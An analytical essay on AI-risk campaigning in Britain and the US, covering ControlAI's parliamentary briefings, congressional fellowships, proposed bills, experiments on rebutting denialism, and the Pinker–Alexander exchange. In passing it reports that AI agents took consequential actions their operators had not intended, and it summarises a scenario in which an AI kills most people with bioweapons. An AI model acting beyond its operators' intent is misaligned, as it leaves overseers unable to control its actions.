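Of the 140 first briefings, 42% were with MPs or their staff, 35% with the Lords and 22% with the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. García Martínez had expected responses to differ by party, but found that a politician's background mattered more, for example whether they had studied computing or worked on environmental problems.

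### What 125 signatures are worth

The figures for May 2026 come from an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. They described the campaign as one of the fastest and most resource-efficient they had found in recent British politics, and recommended giving ControlAI more money. Both belong to the Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI also commented on a draft of the evaluation. The evaluators disclosed all of this and asked readers for criticism.

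The evaluation compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, most of them well known and fairly successful. That is a demanding standard, but the comparison mixes different kinds of politician. ControlAI's 125 supporters include 32 members of the devolved legislatures, whereas some of the other campaigns counted only MPs and peers, or only MPs. The next table uses the evaluation's numbers for members of the Westminster Parliament only. According to the evaluation, ControlAI's 93 supporters there were split almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 were MPs.

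| Campaign | MPs and peers who signed | Time taken | MPs and peers per year | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 93 | 16 months | 70 | 35 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 35 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 87 |
| Friends of the Earth, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 118 |

By this measure, ControlAI recruited MPs about as fast as Zero Hour and much more slowly than the other two. It did better than Zero Hour overall because it recruited about 35 peers a year, compared with Zero Hour's 10. The evaluation counts from December 2024, but García Martínez dates her first meetings to September. Counting from September would lower all of ControlAI's rates by a fifth.

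The evaluators have a good answer to some of this. The other campaigns were about subjects politicians already knew, and Friends of the Earth had well over a hundred staff and got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs. ControlAI had about three people briefing politicians on a danger most of them had never considered. Getting 46 MPs to sign in those circumstances is impressive, though not a record.

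It is harder to say how many of the 125 signed because of a briefing. The 48.5% covers politicians who did not support the campaign before their meeting. Even if all 160 or so meetings were with such politicians, that would account for only about 80 signatures. The other 45 or so must have signed by email or decided before their meeting. The evaluators attribute only five to ten signatures to emails from constituents. Some of the rest may have heard about the campaign from colleagues, which would still be partly due to ControlAI, and others may have agreed with it already.

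The parliamentarians who accepted a meeting were not typical either. One who gives up 45 minutes to hear about AI is probably more open to the argument than one who ignores five emails. If ControlAI briefed the rest too, the share who signed would probably fall well below half. According to the evaluation, ControlAI's supporters make up about 8.9% of all UK parliamentarians, but that figure doesn't measure how persuasive the briefings are, because many parliamentarians have never had a meeting.

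Signing also takes fairly little commitment. The evaluators rated ControlAI's request as a high commitment, but the statement opens with what Nobel laureates and chief executives have said about extinction, and a signatory can accept that they said it without sharing their view. It ends with a request that Britain keep its earlier promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems. The sentence in between commits signatories to more, namely the claim that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security".

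Supporters can also want quite different things. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Ahmed (2026) asked Luciana Berger, the member of the House of Lords who was leading the campaign in July 2026, what success would look like. She wanted the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat and to invest seriously in Britain's own AI capabilities. Those aims may be compatible, but a minister could deliver the investment without doing anything to recognise the threat.

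In September 2026, over 70 MPs and peers signed a letter that went further than the earlier statement by calling for a ban on superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). If all of them had also signed the statement, about three-quarters of its Westminster supporters as of May were willing to call for a ban. The overlap may be smaller, since the letter came out three days after Jacob Coxon's resignation thread and may have attracted new people. The letter is still better evidence of conviction than the statement, because its signatories were asking for something the government had not promised and did not want.

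### The missing comparison group

Nobody knows what these parliamentarians would have done without a briefing. García Martínez herself says their interest also grew because harms such as sexualised deepfakes had become hard to ignore and AI was visibly improving. Both developments would have affected politicians who never met her as well.

A randomised trial could separate the effect of the briefings from these other influences. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes one he ran in a southern state legislature. He provided information about bills at random and looked at whether it changed legislators' positions.

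ControlAI could do something similar with its briefings. It could list parliamentarians it has not yet contacted, invite a random half of them this year and the rest next year, and count how often each half mentions superintelligence in Parliament. The official record of debates is public and searchable, so measuring the outcome would take little work. To deal with self-selection, the researchers would have to compare everyone invited, including those who declined, with everyone not yet invited.

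Politicians talk to each other, and ControlAI relies on this to spread its message, but it would seriously complicate the trial. The same Niskanen Center programme describes research which found that when a legislator joins a new committee partway through a term, the colleagues who usually sponsor bills with that legislator start voting with them more often on the committee's subject. If briefed MPs influence their colleagues similarly, the comparison group would hear the message second-hand and the trial would understate its effect. ControlAI could reduce the problem by randomising whole groups, such as the MPs of one region, but there are few such groups, so the result would be less precise.

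Backbenchers also don't decide most government policy. The evaluators counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one between ministers and ControlAI. They note that the comparison isn't like-for-like, because ControlAI concentrates on Parliament. ControlAI also briefed the prime minister's office. Still, the gap suggests that the 125 signatures may be better evidence of what Parliament has heard than of what ministers have heard.

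### Fellows in congressional offices

Some people who worry about catastrophic AI risk have paid for staff in Washington as well as briefings. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported for Politico that Open Philanthropy, a large funder backed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Bordelon wrote that the network was pushing policymakers to put an AI apocalypse at the top of the agenda, which could crowd out other worries and benefit the leading AI companies with ties to the network. Lazzaro (2023) repeated the findings in Fortune a few days later and described the influence as covert.

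Politico's later article *DC vs. Silicon Valley* reported that staff funded by Open Philanthropy worked for all three senators whom Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, had asked to look into AI. More than half a dozen sceptical researchers told Politico that the network was "skewing how policymakers discuss AI safety".

The Horizon Institute for Public Service ran the main fellowship programme. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes its purpose as bringing people who understand technology into government, through placements of one or two years. Open Philanthropy, an early backer of OpenAI, was its first funder. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such fellows' salaries. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Horizon replied that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and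 that it did not screen applicants for ideology. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans and six with Democrats.

The criticism was about priorities within AI policy, so the balance between the parties does not really answer it. The fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic offices could all think extinction matters more than biased algorithms. This could happen without Horizon screening for that view, if people who hold it are the most likely to apply.

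Horizon does have a point about expertise. García Martínez quotes an advocate who met a director of one congressional district office in 2025 and had to supply materials explaining what a data centre is. Staff at other offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws don't protect people at AI companies. If such an office takes on someone who understands AI, that person will probably influence the office's views on it, whoever pays the salary.

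Whether the fellows skewed the debate also depends on what policymakers in Washington would have heard without them. The same advocate counted 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. Those lobbyists also work on tax, privacy and other issues, and a fellow who helps draft a bill may have more influence than several people who only visit. Comparing a dozen fellows with 299 lobbyists therefore doesn't settle the argument, though it makes it harder to claim that worries about extinction were the only well-funded message.

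Politico showed that the fellows had access, but not that they had influence. To measure influence, someone would have to compare offices that took a fellow with similar offices that applied for one without getting one, and see whether their bills and public statements diverged.

There is some evidence that the supposed takeover did not put an AI apocalypse at the top of the agenda for most members of Congress. *What Washington Says About AGI* used one AI model to search for every member's public statements about AI and another to score them. Only about 20 members seemed to take artificial general intelligence seriously, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and about a third of those were mainly worried about losing a race to China. For 151 members, the search found nothing substantial. The scores are noisy, as the writer admits, and a commenter who works in policy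 warned that what politicians say can differ from how they vote.

Three of the members of Congress most concerned about safety had technical backgrounds. Bill Foster used neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a degree in computer science, and Don Beyer was studying for a master's degree in machine learning. They may have needed less persuading or have looked for the arguments themselves.

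### Bills and amendments

By late 2026 legislators in both countries had proposed measures that would have seemed outlandish when ControlAI began its briefings. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026).

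The announcement came about two weeks after Coxon's thread, but Sanders was already working on the bill, so the thread can't have given him the idea, though it may have affected the bill's timing or reception. A bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act appeared in July, around the time of the Hugging Face incident. The timing suggests a link, but a bill can take months to draft. ControlAI, which had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices by May, is another of many possible influences.

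One British proposal can be traced much more closely. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, drafted an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with ControlAI's input and tabled it in March 2026. The amendment, known as NC12, would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as one that threatened critical infrastructure or large-scale loss of life. It would also require a report on the causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it, including at least two who had signed ControlAI's statement.

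A campaign group briefed politicians, some of them signed a statement, and one of them wrote a proposed law with the group's help. No newspaper article or video about AI risk has nearly as clear a connection to a piece of legislation. But the connection is only to a proposal, and an MP can table an amendment that has no prospect of passing.

On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in Britain. He used a procedure that lets a backbencher propose a law in a short speech, and such bills seldom pass without the government's help. Coxon posted his thread on the same day, so it can't have prompted the bill. On 11 September ControlAI published the letter from more than 70 parliamentarians, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. They asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill and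 seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

Ministers were already becoming more worried about AI, and they gave other reasons. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement by the AI minister, set out the government's view on 7 September, the day before both the bill and the thread. It cited tests by Britain's AI Security Institute showing that the length of the cyber tasks AI models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. It also said that over the summer OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute had all reported cases of AI agents taking consequential actions that their operators had not intended. Politicians don't always say what persuaded them, and campaigners may have helped ministers to see these incidents as part of a larger problem. Still, the statement is better evidence that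 tests and incidents influenced ministers than that campaigning did.

In October the government tabled its own AI amendment to the cyber security bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to find out how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with detailed rules and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), a critic of the clause, argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would go much further, letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refuse.

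ControlAI may not deserve credit for the government's amendment, although seven months earlier its ally had proposed an amendment to the same bill, NC12, on shutting down AI systems in an emergency. The government's amendment is about investigating and testing systems, and the summer's incidents would be reason enough for a government to want that power. NC12 may have made ministers more willing to use this bill, or they may have chosen it because it was the cyber security bill already going through Parliament. Smith also complained that the government had tabled its clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, with probably a single day for debate. The backbenchers whom ControlAI had spent two years briefing would have had very little time to change it.

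## What experiments on rebuttal have found

Legislators and voters also hear from people who think the danger from AI is imaginary, and campaigners have to decide whether to answer them. A rebuttal can restore a belief that an opponent's claim has weakened. It can make the audience trust the opponent less, which may matter the next time that person speaks. But it can also spread the claim to people who would otherwise never have heard it. Leaving trust aside, one can weigh the gain against the loss like this:

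net benefit = (people who had already heard the claim × damage repaired) − (people who first hear it in the rebuttal × damage left)

A rebuttal reverses only part of the change in opinion that a claim causes on its own. Experiments can measure how much it reverses and how much remains. But they usually show the claim to everyone who gets the rebuttal, so campaigners can't use them to estimate how many people a reply would reach who hadn't already seen the claim.

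### Six debates with Mr Miller

*Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (Schmid and Betsch, 2019) reports six online experiments with 1,773 people in Germany and the United States. In five of them, participants learned about a vaccine against dysomeria, an invented disease, and then heard or read a radio discussion in which a man called Mr Miller opposed the vaccine. He demanded that it be 100% safe and used a conspiracy theory to question whether people could trust those recommending it.

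Some participants heard no reply to Miller. Others also heard from Mr Smith, who spoke for the scientific consensus. In one version he gave a topic rebuttal, which answers a claim with facts about the subject. He said, for example, that independent laboratories screen every batch of the vaccine. In another he gave a technique rebuttal, which exposes the faulty method of argument behind a claim. He explained that Miller was expecting the impossible, since no medical product is completely safe, not even aspirin. In a third version he gave both rebuttals.

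Before and after the discussion, participants rated their intention to get vaccinated or, in the fifth experiment, to act against climate change. The table shows the average change on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | Participants | No reply | Topic or technique rebuttal | Both rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. German students, vaccine | 112 | −19.9 | −8.3 | −5.6 |
| 2. German adults, vaccine | 164 | −17.0 | −9.7 | −0.7 |
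| 3. German adults, vaccine | 201 | −15.5 | −7.1 | −4.2 |
| 4. American adults, vaccine | 227 | −12.1 | −5.1 | −3.0 |
| 5. Mailing list and social media users, climate | 148 | −0.5 | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| 6. American adults, vaccine | 921 | −13.4 | −2.5 | −2.6 |

Schmid and Betsch pooled the experiments and found that people who got any rebuttal did better than those who got none, by 0.57 standard deviations on intention and 0.49 on attitude. Their estimates for each kind of rebuttal are lower. Topic rebuttals improved intention by 0.33 and attitude by 0.21, and technique rebuttals improved both by 0.31. These lower figures understate the benefit over no rebuttal, because each comparison group included people who had received the other kind.

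Rebuttal prevented only part of the harm. In the largest experiment, a single rebuttal prevented about four-fifths of the fall in intention, but in the second it prevented less than half. In every vaccine experiment, people were on average less willing to get vaccinated after the discussion than before it, even when Smith replied. Schmid and Betsch warn advocates not to expect too much from taking part.

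Using both kinds of rebuttal had no clear advantage over using one. The combination looked much better in the second experiment, but there was no difference in the sixth, which was more than five times as large. A speaker with a minute of airtime can therefore use whichever kind they do best. Schmid and Betsch think training in technique rebuttals is especially useful, because the same five techniques recur across scientific subjects, while speakers have to learn new facts for each one.

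Attacking an opponent's method can lower the audience's opinion of the speaker. In the third experiment, the technique rebuttal ended by calling Miller's claims "not tenable". On its own, this rebuttal had little effect, and participants thought worse of Smith's character than when he gave the other replies. Schmid and Betsch suspected that the sentence was too harsh and replaced it in the later American experiments. The weak result may also have been due to chance, since each group had only about 50 people.

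It is less clear that rebuttals lower trust in an opponent. Schmid and Betsch tested whether the technique rebuttal worked by making Miller seem less persuasive or his arguments seem weaker, and found no evidence that it did. It also didn't make people better at recognising attempts to persuade them. These tests used the smaller experiments and could have missed modest effects, but they give campaigners no reason to expect that one good reply will discredit a commentator.

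### The weaker result on climate

In the climate experiment, Miller pointed to squirrels in the Canadian Yukon that had started giving birth 18 days earlier, and argued that animals adapt well to a changing environment. Smith's technique rebuttal accused him of cherry-picking a single species. As the table shows, Miller hardly changed participants' intention to act against climate change, so there was little effect for Smith to counter. Participants could also choose to donate a possible €15 prize to an environmental organisation, and neither Miller nor Smith detectably changed how many chose to do so.

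Miller made people's attitudes to climate action slightly less favourable. The technique rebuttal reduced this shift, but the topic rebuttal had no detectable effect. Participants were unusually committed, with an average starting attitude of 92 out of 100, and Miller's point about squirrels may have been unconvincing.

This experiment is still the more relevant one for AI risk. Like climate change, AI is a collective danger that most people can affect only indirectly, through politics or donations, whereas getting vaccinated is a personal decision that takes a few minutes. The result comes from 148 people, too few to build a strategy on, but it suggests that the vaccine results are an optimistic guide.

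### The fear of backfire

Schmid and Betsch found no sign of a backfire effect, in which correcting people makes them hold a false belief more strongly. Many communicators have worried about this effect, especially when a correction threatens people's politics. In the American experiments, Miller influenced conservatives more than liberals, and conservatives also benefited more from the reply. A technique rebuttal preserved about 14 points of intention among conservatives and 7 among liberals.

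The "conservative" group included people in the political centre, because it covered anyone above 37.5 on a scale where 100 was the most conservative. The pattern also did not appear in the German samples. The evidence against a backfire effect is stronger. The Logic of Science's *Is the "backfire effect" real?* (2026) summarises a larger project by Wood and Porter, who tested corrections of 52 statements on 10,100 people and could not produce a backfire effect with any of the statements. Sander van der Linden, a psychologist at Cambridge who was not involved in Schmid and Betsch's work, told Scientific American that researchers had perhaps been "overselling" the effect.

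### When to stay away

If a debate is going ahead anyway, these results favour taking part. But Schmid and Betsch make an exception for an advocate whose refusal would get the debate cancelled, because then the audience would not hear the misleading claims.

In their largest experiment, attending left an average loss of 2.5 points, while refusing left a loss of 13.4 points if the debate continued without a reply. If the organisers cancel the debate, there is no loss. Refusing is therefore better only if it has more than about an 80% chance of stopping the debate. Most broadcasters can find another guest, so few speakers have that much influence over them.

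A written rebuttal can spread the claim to people who had not heard it. With the same figures, a rebuttal repairs 10.9 points of damage in someone who had already heard the claim and leaves 2.5 points of damage in someone who had not. It therefore does more harm than good if it introduces the claim to more than about four new people for each person who already knew it. With the figures from the second experiment, even one new person for each person who already knew it would be too many. A newspaper article answering a blog post that a thousand people have read would do more harm than good by either set of figures, whereas a reply to a commentator with millions of followers would probably do more good than harm.

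### Telling the audience where the evidence lies

Journalists can also protect an audience before a debate begins. A debate with one guest on each side can make the evidence look evenly divided when it isn't, a problem known as false balance. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) reports three laboratory experiments that tested two remedies, using mock television debates about the dysomeria vaccine. The 887 participants were almost all German university students.

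One remedy changed the guest list from three on each side to five supporters of the vaccine and one opponent. This had no reliable effect, even in the third experiment, where all the guests spoke. Most viewers could recall how many guests were on each side, so they had noticed the imbalance but gave it little weight.

The other remedy was a short text, shown before the debate, that explained false balance and mentioned that viewers might encounter it. In both experiments that used it, the text reduced the damage to people's intention to get vaccinated and their confidence in the vaccine, but it protected their general attitude in only one. The text left viewers to judge for themselves whether the debate was falsely balanced.

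A rebuttal had a larger effect than the warning. It accounted for about 8% and 13% of the variation in how intentions changed in the two experiments, compared with 4% and 2% for the warning. But the warning helped just as much whether or not anyone rebutted the opponent, so it is useful when a programme has no qualified guest or gives that guest no time to respond.

Schmid and colleagues note that balance is misleading only if the evidence is unequal. AI experts disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe, so anyone introducing a debate on AI risk accurately would have to tell viewers that the experts are divided. That would help a campaigner whose opponent claims that no serious researcher is worried, but it would contradict a campaigner who claims that the experts agree.

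### A meta-analysis that seemed to find nothing

Schmid and Betsch's results seem to conflict with a 2023 meta-analysis by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín, which combined the results of 75 studies of corrections to misinformation about science. They concluded that attempts to debunk the misinformation were, on average, unsuccessful. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, small enough that it could have been due to chance.

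Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, argued that this result came from combining two different quantities. Suppose a false claim raises belief from 20 to 60 on a 100-point scale, and a correction lowers it to 40. The correction effect is the 20-point fall, and the persistence effect is the 20 points by which belief still exceeds its starting level. The meta-analysis counted correction as positive and persistence as negative, so the average in this example would be zero, even though the correction reversed half the rise in belief.

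Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compared this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds, loses five, and hears that the diet had no effect. When he analysed the two quantities separately, he found a correction effect of 0.48 standard deviations and a persistence effect of 0.39. People correct their beliefs, but only partly, as happened with Mr Miller.

Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, estimated the correction effect at 0.39 and wrote that they had never suggested corrections did nothing. They had wanted to know whether a correction removes a false belief, which is harder than weakening it. Only 28% of the experiments measured both quantities, so using only those would have discarded most of the evidence. They also found signs that researchers tend not to publish studies in which a correction failed. If so, the true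 effect is probably smaller than 0.39.

Butler and colleagues have the stronger argument about the headline, since few readers would guess that an average near zero could mean that corrections half worked. Simmons warns against relying on any of these averages, including his own, because the underlying studies differ so much. Still, the averages show the same general pattern as the debate experiments.

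### From beliefs to policies, and from minutes to months

Someone can accept a correction about a vaccine's safety and still oppose making it compulsory. *Combatting the persuasive effects of misinformation* (2025) argues that research on misinformation focuses too much on whether people think a claim is accurate and too little on their attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Schmid and Betsch measured attitudes and intentions, but none of their experiments asked about a law, and their only measure close to behaviour was the climate donation, which did not change.

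Effects also seem to shrink outside the laboratory. A 2020 meta-analysis by Walter and colleagues, quoted in one of the papers that Chan and Albarracín examine in their reply, found that fact-checking had weak effects on beliefs, which became negligible as studies came closer to real life. Op-eds show the same gap between experiments and ordinary reading, so there is little reason to expect rebuttals to differ.

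There is also no good evidence that the effect of a rebuttal lasts. Schmid and Betsch questioned participants in their third experiment again after a week, but dropped the analysis because those who returned had responded differently in the first session from those who didn't. Among people who heard no rebuttal, intention had fallen by 25 points for those who later dropped out and by only 12 for those who returned. Among people who heard both rebuttals, it had fallen by about 1 point for the dropouts and nearly 6 for the others. Comparing only the people who returned would have made the rebuttals look less useful than they were.

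Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist whose early experiments with Jason Reifler helped make the backfire effect famous, reviewed the wider evidence in *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions*. He concluded that corrections usually make beliefs somewhat more accurate, but that the improvement often fades or is undone when politicians and the media keep repeating a falsehood that people find more congenial. In his account, false beliefs persist because people hear them repeated more often than they hear them corrected.

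A single reply to a popular commentator should therefore have a smaller lasting effect than an op-ed that introduces a new subject. About half the effect of the op-eds described earlier remained after a month, but nobody was publishing the opposite view to the same readers every week.

### Warning letters to legislators

Politicians have a reason to care about rebuttals even if voters soon forget them, because a public correction can damage their reputation. In *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, Nyhan and Reifler (2014) tested this on 1,169 state legislators before the November 2012 election. The legislators served in nine American states that each had a local branch of PolitiFact, an organisation that rates politicians' statements for accuracy.

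Nyhan and Reifler sent a random third of the legislators three letters about the harm a bad rating could do them. According to Poynter (2013), the letters warned that "Politicians who lie put their reputations and careers at risk". Another third received letters that mentioned only a study of the accuracy of politicians' statements, and the rest received nothing. The researchers then counted how many legislators, before election day, got a PolitiFact rating of "half true" or worse or had a claim questioned in the press.

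Only 5 of the legislators who received the warning (1.3%) were caught, compared with 22 of the others (2.8%). The risk fell by more than half. But if the warned legislators had been caught at the same rate as the others, the number would have been about 11, so the result depends on roughly six people.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than the abstract suggests. Nyhan and Reifler used one-sided tests, which look only for a change in the predicted direction, and their main result had a p-value of 0.028. A two-sided test would roughly double that, to just above the usual limit of 0.05. A simpler one-sided test of the same counts gave a value just under 0.07. The letters may well have worked, but the experiment needs repeating with a more common outcome.

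Legislators who were sent warning letters did not appear in fewer news articles or publish less on their websites, so the letters do not seem to have silenced them. They may have avoided specific claims that a journalist could check, but the experiment did not test this.

The experiment measured the accuracy of legislators' public statements, not their beliefs or votes. Nobody rebutted their arguments either, since the letters only warned them that somebody might. For AI, a similar warning might discourage a legislator from claiming that no scientist takes the risk of extinction seriously, which a fact-checker could easily disprove. It would not deter a legislator from calling extinction far-fetched, because that is a judgement about the future, and it would not persuade either legislator to support a bill.

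### From settled findings to a disputed forecast

The vaccine experiments have a clear standard of success, because participants learn from the scenario that the vaccine is safe and recommended. The rebuttal has worked if people end the debate with the opinion they started with. AI risk has no such standard, because nobody can show that a reader has become less accurate when a sceptic's article lowers their estimate of the chance of extinction from 10% to 5%. Calling the sceptic a denier assumes that the sceptic is wrong.

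Opponents can also turn a technique rebuttal on the person using it. A campaigner who wants companies to prove that an AI system is safe before they release it is asking for something close to what Mr Miller asked of the vaccine, and an opponent could call that an impossible expectation. An opponent could say the same of a sceptic who rejects all regulation until someone proves that a catastrophe is coming. People who suspect chief executives of exaggerating the danger to attract investment are alleging a hidden motive, as conspiracy theorists do, but companies sometimes have hidden motives. Pointing out that a commentator has no expertise in AI is fair if the commentator has claimed some, but it doesn't show that the commentator is wrong, particularly when experts disagree.

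The audiences also differ in what they already believe. Before the vaccine debates, the average attitude to vaccination ranged from 70 to 87 out of 100, so Smith was defending something most people already accepted. Large majorities support safety rules for AI, so a campaigner defending those rules is in much the same position. But most listeners never believed that AI will probably kill everyone, so a rebuttal defending that claim has little belief to restore.

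The experiments apply best to checkable claims, such as who signed a statement or what an AI model did in a test. Readers will probably believe a clear correction of such a claim, at least for a while, but it may not change what they think about the danger. A reader who learns that Geoffrey Hinton did sign the statement on extinction can still think he is mistaken.

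## Rebuttals in the AI risk debate

A campaigner who wants to answer commentators without expertise in AI first has to decide who counts as one. Steven Pinker, who calls most scenarios of AI doom preposterous, is a Harvard psychologist, and Scott Alexander, the blogger who challenged him to a debate in September 2026, is a psychiatrist. Anyone who dismisses Pinker because he isn't an AI researcher has to dismiss Alexander for the same reason.

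Expertise also varies from claim to claim. Jacob Coxon worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years, so he could say with some authority what people there believed, but he had no comparable experience of forecasting whether humanity would survive the next five years. Two days after Coxon's resignation thread, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science, wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that Coxon was in a position to speak to some of his claims, while others were outside his expertise.

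Non-expert commentary is therefore better defined claim by claim, as public argument from someone who has not worked on the claim's subject. By this definition, Pinker is an expert on how human intelligence works but not on how much the next AI model will improve. The distinction nearly disappears for the probability of extinction, because nobody has a record of accurate forecasts on anything similar.

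Some commentary hardly depends on technical knowledge. In *The death of humanity*, Messer (2026) assured Fortune's readers that extinction is not coming and that "everyone selling you that story is selling you something". The second claim is about motives, and knowing how to train a neural network doesn't help much in judging it.

### Pinker and Alexander

Pinker was sceptical about AI catastrophe in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In 2022 he discussed language models by email with Alexander, Marcus, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and others. Aaronson recalled in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, and he and Alexander by its abilities. They were still arguing in 2026.

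On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, published in the online magazine Quillette. Pinker (2026) called debates with an audience vote "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", because they reduce a complex issue to two sides, reward clever put-downs and depend on who is in the audience. He then offered four arguments. The first was that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that can keep growing until an AI knows everything. In Pinker's view, an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

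Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, published in his newsletter, Astral Codex Ten. He argued that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that nobody has a good reason to think progress will stop just short of human ability. He reminded Pinker that early models had failed to add one trophy to two, and that Pinker had doubted larger models would do much better. GPT-4 could do the sum, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem. He also argued that intelligence behaves like a single quantity in practice. People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, researchers have found the same pattern in rats, primates and birds, and the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets.

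Alexander's argument about capabilities is stronger than Pinker's, since later progress has weakened Pinker's doubts. But a mind can get further without experiments in mathematics than in any other subject, so solving a famous equation is weak evidence against Pinker's point about observation. To cause extinction, even a vastly more capable AI would also have to end up with dangerous goals, and Pinker disputes that it would. Someone could therefore accept everything Alexander wrote about GPT-6 and still disagree with him about extinction.

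In the last section's terms, this was a topic rebuttal, but it also included an insult. Alexander called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and imagined reading it back to him on a stage, asking "Really?" after each sentence. He had earlier accused Pinker on X of saying, or promoting others who said, that people who fear AI do so only because they are male, and that their unconventional lives make them untrustworthy. Pinker denied making personal attacks. Schmid and Betsch suspected that a much milder sentence had turned listeners against the speaker in one of their vaccine debates. Alexander's subscribers may have enjoyed the insult, but it probably didn't help him persuade Pinker's admirers.

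Pinker next replied in Quillette on 23 November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), a 52-minute read. He took Alexander's "Really?" as the title of the first part and opened with the most lurid passage of *AI 2027*, the scenario Alexander had co-written. In that passage, an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker pointed out that 2027 was only about six weeks away, but added that it was the authors' single most likely year when they published the scenario, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

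Quoting an opponent's most extreme passage is a good way to make them look silly, but it also publicises the passage. Some of Quillette's readers had presumably never heard of *AI 2027* before Pinker opened his piece by describing how it ends.

In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Hollis Robbins (2026) judged the exchange in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand and thought Alexander and Pinker agreed more than they seemed to. According to Robbins, both think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. If so, a legislator who read the exchange could vote the same way whichever man they thought had won.

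### Pinker's signature

On 18 November, between Alexander's letter and his own long reply, Pinker signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". His name is listed first. Someone who knew only that he had signed a statement about dangerous AI six weeks after a famous rebuttal might conclude that the rebuttal had persuaded him.

The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build the technology it warns about, using its reputation for safety to attract investors, and lobbying for regulation that benefits it. People can believe all of this whether they think Anthropic's warnings are true, which would make the company reckless, or false, which would mean it is misleading the public. The signatories clearly did not share one view of extinction risk. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, noted that they included Beff Jezos, the online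 name of Guillaume Verdon, who is associated with a movement to accelerate AI. Nate Soares and several leaders of the campaign group PauseAI also signed. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

Pinker published his long attack on doom forecasts five days after the statement came out. Four days later he appeared on Michael Shermer's podcast, in an episode titled *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026). The subtitle of his September letter had already said that the dangers of AI are real, so his signature is consistent with what he thought before Alexander replied. Dropping one of his four arguments or raising his estimate of the risk would be better evidence that he had changed his mind.

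### Arguing about motives

The same statement complicates another rebuttal. In September, The Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria* linked the alarm about AI to the "colossal" money and power at stake, citing an AI company preparing to sell shares to the public. In October, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) answered commentators who think companies invented the danger to advertise their products, distract people from present harms or get governments to ban competitors.

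Alexander rejected these theories, arguing that AI experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be very stupid. He supported the first point with a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority.

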